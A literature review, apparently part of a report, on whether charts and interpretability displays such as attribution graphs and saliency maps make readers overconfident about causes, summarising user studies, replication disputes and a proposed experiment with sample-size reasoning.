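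In the first experiment, online participants saw how many people in a sample had received a treatment, carried a certain gene and caught a disease. They divided 100 votes between two explanations, that the treatment prevented the disease and that it had no effect. Small causal diagrams with arrows illustrated the explanations. Each participant saw the counts in a plain table, in rows of dots (one per person), or in one of three kinds of bar chart, two of them interactive. The analysis covered 408 people.

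Kale and colleagues compared the log odds implied by each person's votes with the causal support. An ideal reader's log odds would rise one for one with causal support, giving a slope of 1. The actual slopes were far below 1 for every display. With a hypothetical slope of 0.3, a reader in the example above would give the treatment 66 votes instead of 90. When the data favored neither explanation, people using most displays gave the treatment fewer than half the votes, and with the rows of dots they fell short by as much as 20 points.

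A second experiment gave 519 people four possible explanations and asked whether the gene was a confounder, affecting both the disease and how well the treatment worked. When the data favored none of the four, participants who used any of the charts underestimated the probability that the gene was a confounder. In both experiments, people responded more to evidence against a causal link than to evidence for one, and when samples were large, they were less certain than they should have been. No chart was reliably better than the plain table.

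Carelessness may explain some of this insensitivity. The original plan for excluding inattentive people would have removed 48% of the first sample, so the researchers loosened it and removed 26%. But in the second experiment, most of those who described how they reached their answers gave a sensible method for at least part of the task.

*Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (Borland, Wang and Gotz, 2024) reviews this literature and concludes that people tend to see causes in charts that show only correlations. Kale's participants mostly made the opposite error. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Xiong's participants could agree or disagree with one causal statement, while Kale's had to divide their votes among explanations, including one in which the treatment did nothing. A published attribution graph is more like Xiong's task, because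 it usually comes with one account of the model and readers have to think of others themselves.

One finding about interaction seems relevant to the graph viewer. Participants could click on one of the bar charts to filter the data, for example to see only people who had received the treatment. In the first experiment, those who never clicked gave answers almost unrelated to the evidence, while those who clicked did about as well as people with other displays. But clicking to regroup the bars in another chart didn't help, and may have hurt. Kale and colleagues suggest that interaction helps only when people deliberately look for views that would distinguish the competing explanations.

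### Showing what would have happened otherwise

A chart can also show the comparison that people fail to make for themselves. Suppose an analyst selects the large houses in a set of property sales and finds that they cost more than the rest, but the large houses may also be newer or in better areas. A counterfactual display adds a third group of smaller houses that resemble the large ones in every other recorded way. If these cost nearly as much, size probably isn't the reason for the high prices.

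*Improving Visualization Interpretation Using Counterfactuals* (Kaul, Borland and colleagues, 2021) tested a display that includes counterfactual data on 30 participants, half of whom saw that data. Participants rated how confident they were that a variable influenced an outcome, from 1 to 7. For weak relationships, confidence averaged 3.3 with the counterfactual data and 4.3 without it. For strong relationships, both averages were about 5. When the 15 participants who hadn't seen the counterfactual data repeated one weak task with it, their average confidence fell from 5.3 to 3.1. On a strong task, it didn't change significantly.

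This looks like the right kind of correction, but it is partly circular. The researchers classified a relationship as weak or strong by how much the selected group differed from the counterfactual group, and the extra chart showed people that same difference. The experiment therefore shows that people pay attention to the comparison, but not that they end up with true beliefs about causes. The display also made no significant difference on one task with a weak relationship, about the dates of COVID-19 lockdowns, possibly because people already had views about lockdowns.

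*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* (Wang, Borland and Gotz, 2024) measured the accuracy and confidence of 32 people's answers. On questions about what would happen to the data if some variable changed, answers were most accurate with the counterfactual charts. A simpler prediction task showed no significant difference across the three displays, but its correct answers came from a withheld part of the same dataset, which tests prediction more than causal understanding. People took an average of 232 seconds on the harder questions with the counterfactual charts, compared with 131 when they saw only the selected group. Their average confidence was also highest with the counterfactual charts, although some said that the additional information could "muddy the waters".

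Interpretability researchers can make a stronger version of this comparison by running perturbation experiments. They can suppress a feature and run the model again, rather than search for similar cases in which the feature happened to be inactive. Kaul's results suggest that readers who see the outcome of such a test next to the graph might lose confidence in the weak links but stay confident in the strong ones. This would be worth testing directly.

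### Arrows in drawings of machines

The charts in these experiments had no arrows, and arrows make an attribution graph look causal. *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams* (Heiser and Tversky, 2006) provides the closest evidence. Heiser and Tversky gave each student a labeled drawing of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system and asked for a written description. Half the drawings had arrows showing the order in which the parts operated.

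The researchers divided the 67 usable descriptions into small units of meaning and sorted these into structure (what the parts are and where they sit) and function (what the parts do and what results). Students who saw arrows wrote an average of 2.2 units about function and 0.5 about structure, compared with 1.3 about function and 1.7 about structure for students who saw no arrows. The students who saw arrows also used more verbs such as "push" and "lift", and fewer forms of "to be".

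In a second experiment, students read a description of a machine and drew it. Arrows appeared in 67% of the drawings based on a description of how the machine worked, but in only 16% of those based on a description of its parts. People evidently share a convention of using arrows to show how something works.

This result doesn't quite show that arrows make people infer causes. Heiser and Tversky tried to separate statements about motion from statements about causes, but found the distinction unhelpful because the students mixed the two. They also note that one arrow can stand for a sequence, a path, a force or several of these at once, and that many scientific diagrams don't make clear which is meant. The arrows in their drawings were accurate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would accept wrong ones.

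An arrow in an attribution graph has a more specific meaning than any of these. It shows the calculated effect of one feature on another in the local replacement model, so a reader who interprets it as a cause within that model is right and isn't making the breakfast mistake of taking a correlation for a cause. A reader who then assumes that the original model works the same way goes beyond what the graph supports. None of the chart experiments tested whether readers make that assumption. They do show that people often fail to notice when a conclusion goes further than the evidence, which is a reason to expect the same error with attribution graphs, though the experiments didn't measure it.

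The node labels are closer to the breakfast case because they are based on an association. Researchers usually name a feature after the passages in which it is most active. The arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" may represent a correctly computed effect even if "Texas" is a poor name for what the first feature does.

### The brain-image dispute

Pictures might also make people more confident in an explanation without changing what they think it says. The best-known claim about this effect concerns brain scans. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 students three short articles about invented brain-imaging studies, each containing a bad argument. One article concluded that watching television improves math skills, on the grounds that television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph of the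 same results and one with no picture. For each article, they rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense.

The ratings were highest with the brain image. A bar graph didn't raise them above those for text alone, although students thought the articles were better written with either picture. A second experiment, with 128 students, compared the brain image with a colorful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. Ratings were again higher with the brain image, but the difference (t = 1.85) falls just short of the usual significance threshold on a two-sided test. In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies, and those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion. The effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations, which McCabe and Castel describe as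 small to medium.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on this result but had trouble reproducing it. They then ran ten replications with 1,971 people in total, using the BBC article because it had produced the largest original effect. When they combined their data with the original results for that article, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original study. The individual replication results ranged from −0.06 to 0.32, a spread that chance alone could plausibly explain.

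For the BBC article, the larger body of data should clearly settle the question, and any effect is very small. The replications are weaker evidence about the original first experiment, in which the same students compared several formats and the articles contained bad arguments. Gruber and Dickerson (2012) ran a test closer to that experiment in *Persuasive images in popular science*. They also had people judge the reasoning in a science news article, and concluded that images alone may not have a strong effect.

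The evidence that words about the brain make explanations more convincing has held up better than the evidence for brain pictures. In a 2008 experiment described in the review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of which included an irrelevant statement about the brain. The statement made the bad explanations more satisfying but not the good ones. The same thing happened with students in a neuroscience course. Neuroscience experts were not misled, which suggests that researchers may be less susceptible to the effect.

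Michael and colleagues ran five replications of this experiment with about 800 people. Combined with the original data, these showed an increase of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.57. As a share of the scale, that is almost three times the effect of the brain image. They suggest that the image may add little because the accompanying article already mentions the brain. The result also fits the breakfast experiment, in which people drew causal conclusions from plain text at least as often as from any chart. An attribution graph's labels and summary sentence may do more to convince readers than its boxes and arrows.

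### Trivial charts and the feeling of understanding

There is a similar dispute about simple charts. In *Blinded with Science* (2016), Tal and Wansink reported that people were more likely to believe a drug was effective when its description came with a graph that repeated the text. They thought the graph made the claim look scientific. In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), Dragicevic and Jansen reported four replications with 623 people, in which text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to help people understand slightly better how well the drug worked. If a picture improves understanding, people should become somewhat more confident, and an experimenter who measures only persuasion can't distinguish this from overconfidence.

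There is little evidence that merely adding a picture makes people believe a claim. But attribution graphs also lay out a mechanism, and people seem to be poor judges of how well they understand mechanisms. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. After writing a step-by-step explanation of how a device worked, participants rated their understanding lower. This overconfidence, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth, was much weaker for knowledge of facts, procedures and stories than for knowledge of how things work.

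Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion strongest for devices whose working parts people can see. They explain that someone looking at such a device can often work out an answer on the spot, and mistakes this for having known it all along. A finished attribution graph similarly shows a model's apparent working parts. A reader looking at it can trace the path from "Dallas" to "Austin" and feel that they understand it, even if they couldn't predict how suppressing one of the features would change the answer. Rozenblit and Keil didn't test diagrams of this kind or compare people with and without a picture, so the parallel is only suggestive. But their method would be easy to apply. Researchers would rate their understanding of a graph, predict the results of several perturbation experiments, and then rate their understanding again.

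## User studies of explanation tools

Unlike the experiments described so far, user studies of explanation tools involve machine learning models. Participants use software meant to show why a model gives the answers it does, and some of them build models for a living. Hardly any of these studies measured overconfidence as the gap between confidence and accuracy. Most collected ratings of trust, understanding or usefulness, sometimes along with a test of performance.

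### Data scientists and their plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then built these into a dataset and a set of questions, and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company try to spot the problems. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

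Six participants used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a plot can show exactly how age, for example, affects the prediction. The other five used SHAP, which takes a finished model and divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. Both tools showed a ranking of the inputs by importance, a plot for each input and a breakdown of single predictions. Participants received a printed tutorial, explored freely and then answered ten questions, six of which gave them a chance to notice a problem.

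| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set the age of 10% of high earners to 38 | 4 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Listed federal employees under three names | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
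| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model from 20 errors | 8 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 problems, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing one. Participants' confidence that they understood the plots averaged 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

The false ages produced an obvious spike at 38. One participant saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", then decided that it made sense. Another ran a statistical test, got the same result as the plot and reported the highest possible confidence, but the test used the same corrupted data and so wasn't an independent check. Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two others made little use of the tool because it didn't explain enough.

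The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same model and plots. About half saw plots with the input names swapped so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most.

Only 5.6% of people in the survey accurately described the score axis in the plot that broke down a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of plot. The test was strict, since repeating the axis title counted as only superficial understanding. But around half of the descriptions were wrong, often because people mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

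People who saw the altered plots were as confident that the explanations were reasonable as people who saw the real ones, but less confident that the model was reasonable. Those who noticed something odd seem to have blamed the model rather than the tool. Similarly, someone reading an attribution graph could easily mistake a strange path created by the transcoder for a quirk of the language model.

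Other results from the survey are more reassuring. People who read the plots more accurately were also more confident that they understood them (a correlation of 0.49), so their confidence had some basis. Those with more machine learning experience read the plots better and were less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. Interpretability researchers are presumably most like these experienced participants.

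The survey also had no group that worked without plots. Kaur and colleagues attribute the over-trust partly to the visualizations, and several participants' comments support this, but people might have accepted the same bad data just as readily from a table of numbers.

### Heatmaps for an image classifier

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public to judge whether a classifier had labeled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence score. Some also saw an attribution map, a heatmap of the parts of the picture that counted most toward the label. Others also saw three similar pictures with the same label from the classifier's training data, and a control group got no explanation.

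With pictures of everyday things, participants were right 72.4% of the time without an explanation, between 72.1% and 73.9% with the three kinds of heatmap, and 76.1% with similar pictures. A second experiment used only dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart. Accuracy was 61.7% without an explanation, and one kind of heatmap and the similar pictures each lowered it to about 57%. Two-thirds of the labels in the picture pool were wrong, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67% on a representative sample.

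The pool contained many hard cases, including pictures altered to fool the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues left those out and weighted the rest by how often each kind normally occurs, the heatmaps looked more useful. On everyday pictures, accuracy reached 88.8% with a heatmap, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence score and 80.8% for a rule that accepted any label above a certain score.

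But one of the three kinds of heatmap came from a separate network that finds the most prominent object in a picture, not from the classifier, and it helped about as much. The heatmaps may therefore have helped by drawing people's attention to the right part of the picture, without teaching them anything about how the classifier worked. Technical tests have also raised doubts about whether some other heatmaps reflect the model. On dog breeds, people did worse than the simple rule whether or not they had a heatmap.

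In a smaller test, eleven AI experts also did better with similar pictures than with GradCAM, a widely used kind of heatmap.

Nguyen and colleagues found that some common automatic scores for heatmaps, which check whether the highlighted area overlaps the object, poorly predicted how well people performed. Attribution graphs also have automatic scores, such as completeness, but only a test with readers could show whether a graph with a high score helps them understand the model better. Nguyen and colleagues didn't ask participants how sure they were, so their results aren't direct evidence about overconfidence.

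### A chart of a chatbot's personality

Two more recent studies showed people information taken from inside a language model. In the first, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), people designed a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A tool then predicted the chatbot's personality from the model's internal activity.

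To make these predictions, the researchers first had the model respond under opposite instructions, for example to be warm or to be detached. The difference in average activity gave them a direction *b* for empathy, much like the direction that defines a feature. They found directions for seven other traits in the same way, including toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The score for a new system prompt was

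s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

where *a* is the model's activity at the last token of the prompt. The score measures how far the activity extends in the direction of the trait, and the researchers rescaled it so that people could compare traits.

Eighty online participants each wrote a system prompt and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each trait. Then 42 saw the scores in a ring-shaped chart with a wedge for each trait, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with the bot and could change their prompt.

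Afterwards, people who had seen the chart reported trusting the chatbot more than those who had not (an average of 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13), but they were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behavior. The two groups wrote a similar number of prompt versions (1.64 and 1.58) and ended up with similar chatbots. People who had seen the chart still rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, and most wanted to use it again.

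Karny and colleagues infer that the extra trust didn't come from people feeling better able to predict the chatbot. They suggest that transparency may have made people more comfortable. The chart apparently didn't make anyone overconfident in their predictions, but it also didn't measurably improve their ability to predict or design the chatbot. If trust means willingness to rely on the chatbot, the chart may have raised trust without giving people a good reason for it.

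The evidence for the increase in trust is also thin, and a larger study might find no effect. The increase was the only significant result among ten comparisons of survey answers, with a p-value of 0.042 and no correction for the number of tests. The group that saw the chart had reported slightly more trust before seeing it, though not significantly so, and trust didn't change significantly more in one group than in the other.

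Karny and colleagues found that participants' predictions of their chatbots' behavior differed significantly from the tool's scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyze (counting each trait and its opposite separately). Participants expected their chatbots to be more honest and encouraging, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. The researchers take this as a sign that people are bad at predicting their chatbots' behavior and need such tools, but they treated the tool's own scores as correct and did not compare the predictions with how the chatbots behaved in conversation.

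The tool measured some traits better than others. In a test on prompts that another language model had written to express a trait at five levels, the intended level explained up to 90% of the variation in the scores, but only 34% for hallucination (making things up). The researchers also had to convert participants' ratings to the scale of the scores, which they acknowledge may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were. For every trait, people who predicted more of it tended to get higher scores, so their predictions were at least partly right.

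Participants made these predictions only once, before seeing the chart, so the study can't show whether the chart improved them. Experiments with attribution graphs could have the same problem if they take the correct answers from the graph, because participants who read it accurately would get full marks even where it misrepresents the original model.

### Swapping activity between prompts

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built *PatchLens*, a website that lets people without AI training carry out experiments that interpretability researchers run. The site is built around a grid with a row for each token of a prompt and a column for each layer of the model. Each cell uses a technique called the logit lens to show what the model's top prediction would be if it stopped at that layer.

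Users can also drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's, a kind of perturbation experiment called activation patching. In the main example, the model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If the user copies in activity from the middle of the network when it processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the answer becomes "Paris". This shows that the copied activity was enough to change the answer in this pair of prompts, but not that the model stores the information only there.

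In November 2026, Lincroft's team reported comparing PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of a transformer's parts that runs GPT-2, a small older model. According to Lincroft and colleagues, Transformer Explainer's users in an earlier study answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who had read a blog post or watched a video, and said they understood more. For the new comparison, the team randomly assigned 61 people to one of the tools and tested them afterwards.

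| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

People who used Transformer Explainer gave an average of 1.22 more correct answers than people who used PatchLens (95% confidence interval: 0.34 fewer to 2.78 more). The study was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2.2 answers, so it doesn't show which tool taught people more. Of the four experience ratings, only mental demand clearly differed between the groups.

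The PatchLens and Transformer Explainer groups rated their own understanding about equally, although the PatchLens group got fewer answers right. Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to percentages and compared them with accuracy on nine learning objectives. On average, the PatchLens group's ratings were 4.8 points higher than its accuracy, while the Transformer Explainer group's ratings were 10.5 points lower.

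These numbers can't establish that PatchLens made people overconfident. The conversion turns a rating of 3 out of 5 into 50%, but as the researchers point out, a person who chooses 3 isn't claiming to get half the questions right. The contrast between the groups is more informative than either number alone, because both groups' ratings were converted the same way. But about three-quarters of that contrast comes from the difference in correct answers, which could be due to chance or partly to the wording of the test. One question, which accounts for a quarter of the difference in correct answers, was about the model's "weights", a term that appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial.

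Good calibration can also mean knowing which topics one understands best. A self-rating one point higher went with about 28% higher odds of a correct answer on that topic in the PatchLens group and about 9% lower odds in the other group. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and 15 of the 61 participants gave themselves the same rating on every topic. The ratings were somewhat informative about overall knowledge, since people who rated themselves higher on average also scored higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52 in the two groups.

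The test covered general facts, such as that a language model produces text one token at a time. No question required anyone to explain how the model had arrived at a particular answer. In a survey before and after using the tool, participants rated how far they agreed that they could explain why a language model had given one response and not another, but nobody checked whether they could. Agreement rose for more people with PatchLens than with Transformer Explainer, though this too could be chance. People who read attribution graphs may likewise come to believe that they can explain a model's responses.

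Before building PatchLens, the team ran a workshop on the logit lens for 13 graduate students in philosophy. Most said they understood text generation better afterwards, but their confidence in explaining it rose for some and fell for those who had started out most confident. Lincroft and colleagues think these students had become more realistic about what they knew, which is plausible because the same students were making competent observations. But their confidence ratings also had the most room to fall, so some of the drop would probably have happened anyway. Some students said they trusted the technique because of their contact with the people teaching it rather than anything in its output, much as Kaur's participants had trusted tools because they were popular.

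### Ratings from students and specialists

Most evaluations of tools for browsing features have measured whether people like the tools. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but breaks down a layer's activity without imitating its computation. In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave 12 computer science students a browser for such features and asked them to find the one most relevant to "negative emotions". The students then explored a topic of their own and filled in a questionnaire. Average ratings for the tool's components and workflow were all between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5. The researchers didn't report whether the students had found a suitable feature or understood what it did.

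Specialists were more critical in a small pilot reported in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026). Five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability and already knew about sparse autoencoders spent half an hour using a feature browser to explore a model that sorts news articles by topic. They liked the browser overall, but some doubted the quality of the features. A few features had no clear meaning, and some didn't respond as expected when participants tried them on new text. One reason was that the browser showed only a few words around each match, while the rest of the article could also affect a feature. Several participants asked to see the whole article. Without a record of the participants' errors, we can't know whether they doubted the right features.

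User studies also often ask people to rate interpretability. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no special knowledge of the field scored how interpretable features looked. Such scores are useful for comparing methods, but a feature with a clear theme may still play a different role in the model's computation than its theme suggests.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses causal graphs to explain an AI agent that plays a strategy game. These graphs look much more like attribution graphs than the other tools' displays do, but their nodes stand for quantities such as the number of enemy barracks, not pieces of a network's internal activity. The arrows stand for causal effects estimated from recorded games. In an exploratory study, experts found the system useful for examining the agent's broad strategies. As with the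 feature browsers, people can find a tool useful whether or not what they learn from it is true.

### Engineers with a slider

*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying researchers as they read graphs. In it, eight machine learning researchers and engineers looked for two known faults in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In the first, words written on a picture override what the picture shows. In the second, replacing a man with a woman in a photograph makes the model predict a lower-status job.

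Participants saw a ranked list of the components that had contributed most to a wrong answer, with a description of each and pictures that activated it. They first worked with the list alone. Then the researchers gave them a slider that could set a component's activity anywhere from zero to double its original level.

| Outcome (of 8 participants) | Text on the picture | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
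| Recognized the fault | 7 | 8 |
| Identified the responsible component | 6 | 7 |
| Corrected the answer with the slider | 8 | 8 |

In three of the 16 cases, people fixed the answer without identifying the component responsible. One of these people had not recognized the fault either, and fixed the answer on the fourth try.

Correcting a model's answer is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. A participant with a misclassified banana could raise the score for "banana" by boosting banana features, without affecting the cause of the mistake. Another participant said that getting the right answer after removing the text component was "a proof for the hypothesis". Turning off a suspected cause is a better test than boosting the right answer, but turning off another component might have had the same effect. The same caution applies to the Dallas experiments, where researchers changed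 the answer to "Sacramento" by activating California features.

The slider seems to have changed people's reasons for trusting the explanations. Before they had it, two participants expressed strong trust because they found the explanations plausible and thought they fitted the picture. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. Five mentioned limits to their causal conclusions without being asked. One, for example, wondered whether the components were independent of each other. Labarta and colleagues take this as a sign that the slider didn't inflate people's confidence in causal claims.

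That may be right, but everyone used the list before the slider, so practice could explain some of the change. The participants also trusted the experiment, though only one of the eight correctly described what the slider did. Some thought it changed the model's weights or trained it further. Someone who misunderstands the intervention can observe its effect correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

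The faults were also easy to guess. The screen showed the correct label, and participants could see the writing on the picture, or the change from a man to a woman, before they looked at any component. One participant asked for a case that they couldn't have worked out without the tool.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

Searches up to early December 2026 found no experiment in which interpretability researchers studied a circuit or an attribution graph and then answered questions about a mechanism the experimenters already knew. Someone may have run one without publishing it. Lincroft and colleagues also write that almost all the evidence about how people read interpretability results comes from other kinds of tools.

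Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) describes 15- to 30-minute interviews with interpretability researchers about their experiences and difficulties. Interviews can reveal what researchers find confusing, but they are much less likely to reveal the unnoticed mistakes that largely make up overconfidence.

Some recent work tries to automate the interpretation of attribution graphs. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that groups the features in a graph, has one language model describe each group, and uses another to score the descriptions. Researchers would then receive an interpretation along with the graph, and a user study would need to test whether they could tell when the interpretation was wrong.

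*CoAX* (2026) already provides a basic design for such an experiment. In it, 335 online participants tried to predict an AI's decisions about things like wine quality. After training with feedback, they made 18 predictions with an explanation on the screen and 18 without, and a separate group never saw explanations.

To adapt this to attribution graphs, experimenters would run perturbation experiments on the original model and keep the results secret. Each participant would study a graph and predict the results, for example whether "Austin" would still be the most likely answer after someone suppressed the "Texas" features. Participants would also give the probability that each prediction was correct, so experimenters could calculate overconfidence directly.

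A comparison group would do the same prediction task using only the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this group was 60% confident and 55% accurate, so its overconfidence was 5 points. If people with the graph were 80% confident and 75% accurate, both measures would be 20 points higher and overconfidence would still be 5 points. If they were 80% confident but only 60% accurate, overconfidence would be 20 points. A third group could receive the same information as a table or a written summary, to separate the effect of the picture from that of its content.

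The prompts would have to include cases where an informed person would guess wrong about how the model works, because otherwise participants could do well without reading the graph. Experimenters could also follow Kaur's example and alter some of the graphs, perhaps by swapping two labels or deleting an important arrow, to see whether participants became less confident when they had reason to.

Participants should also answer separate questions about the graph, the replacement model and the original model. A single overall score could hide mistakes about the original model, which matter most for a causal explanation.

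Finding enough specialists could be the hardest part. For a comparison of two groups with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of overconfidence among individuals and δ is the difference the experimenters want to detect. If σ were 15 points and δ were 10, they would need about 36 people per group, or 108 for three groups. The studies by Kerrigan and Labarta had 13 participants between them. Experimenters could manage with far fewer than 108 if each person worked under all three conditions with different prompts, because they would then be comparing people with themselves.

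## Earlier interpretability figures that later tests put in doubt

Nobody seems to have tested how attribution graphs affect researchers' beliefs, but researchers have believed other interpretability figures that later tests put in doubt. Disputes over three kinds of figures are well documented: saliency maps of photographs, attention weights over sentences, and lists of text examples for units in the language model BERT. These cases became famous because something went wrong, so they show how interpretability figures can mislead people but not how often this happens.

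Some figures are technically wrong because they don't depend on what readers think they show, while others are accurate but readers conclude too much from them. In either case, the visual format contributed to the mistaken belief only if people would have believed the same data less in another form.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap that gives every pixel a score, like those in Nguyen's study of image classifiers. If a classifier labels a photograph "junco", a small bird, and the map shows the bird's outline, the obvious conclusion is that the classifier recognized the bird. Saliency maps have a different purpose from attribution graphs. As Rai, Zhou and colleagues explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), researchers coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to separate their work from saliency methods,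 which relate inputs to outputs and reveal little about the steps in between.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until all the weights were random. The randomized network can't recognize a bird, so a map that explained the original network's decision should change. They randomized the largest network they tested, the photograph classifier Inception v3, in 17 steps.

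| Method | How it scores a pixel | Map after randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change in the pixel on the class score | Changed |
| GradCAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's activity, weighted by its effect on the class score | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Barely changed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Barely changed |
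| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value | Looked similar, but the signs no longer matched |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient between a blank image and the real one, multiplied by the difference between them | Looked similar, but the signs no longer matched |

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data. Networks trained on these labels memorized more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in a picture of a zero.

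Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model, and found some of them strikingly similar. They explained the resemblance using a tiny network with a single layer of filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units are active in the 3-by-3 area around it. Pixels in a plain patch of sky have the same pattern of active units, so they get the same value, but the pattern changes at an edge. An outline can therefore appear in the map even if the filters are random. A viewer who already knows that the photograph shows a bird may well take the outline as evidence that the network found it.

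Integrated gradients is a more complicated case. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues first reported that the method's maps hardly changed when the network's parameters changed. The method gives a pixel a positive score if the pixel raises the class score and a negative score if it lowers it. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's creators, pointed out in *A Note about* (2018) that the workshop paper had dropped these signs, so a pixel that switched from supporting the label to opposing it looked the same as before.

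The choice of test images caused another problem. About 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black, and integrated gradients gives a black pixel a score of zero whatever the network has learned, if the blank starting image is also black. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation between two maps to nearly 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying the image by random numbers. When they kept the signs of the scores and used the original measure, it dropped to zero.

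This is the best evidence in the saliency dispute that the picture caused a problem independently of the method. The scores had changed a great deal, but the drawing hid the change. Keeping the signs helps only partly. In their later, fuller paper, Adebayo and colleagues displayed positive and negative scores in different colors, and the object's outline was still easy to see. Sundararajan and Taly didn't claim to have shown that the maps were trustworthy, and they said more work was needed on how viewers interpret them.

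*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) later tested viewers directly by asking 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, the classifier's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier, depending on the kind of map, 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background of the picture, and 1 or 2 for one trained on wrong labels.

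Participants mostly judged the classifiers by their predictions. When a classifier relied on the background, most people noticed that the map hadn't highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. Everyone saw a map, so the experiment can't show how much the maps changed people's judgments. Still, there is little sign that a convincing map led people to trust a bad classifier.

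### Doubts about the sanity checks

Other researchers then questioned the randomization test. In a typical photograph from the test data, the object is the only thing worth highlighting, so a map from a random network may resemble a correct map by coincidence. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, avoided this problem by placing two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and training a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test but passed on this task, highlighting both objects when the network was random and only the espresso after training.

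In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) identified a different flaw in the sanity checks: a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two samples of noise have nothing in common. They also blurred the highest-scoring patches of each photograph and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did better on this test than the plain gradient, which had passed the sanity checks.

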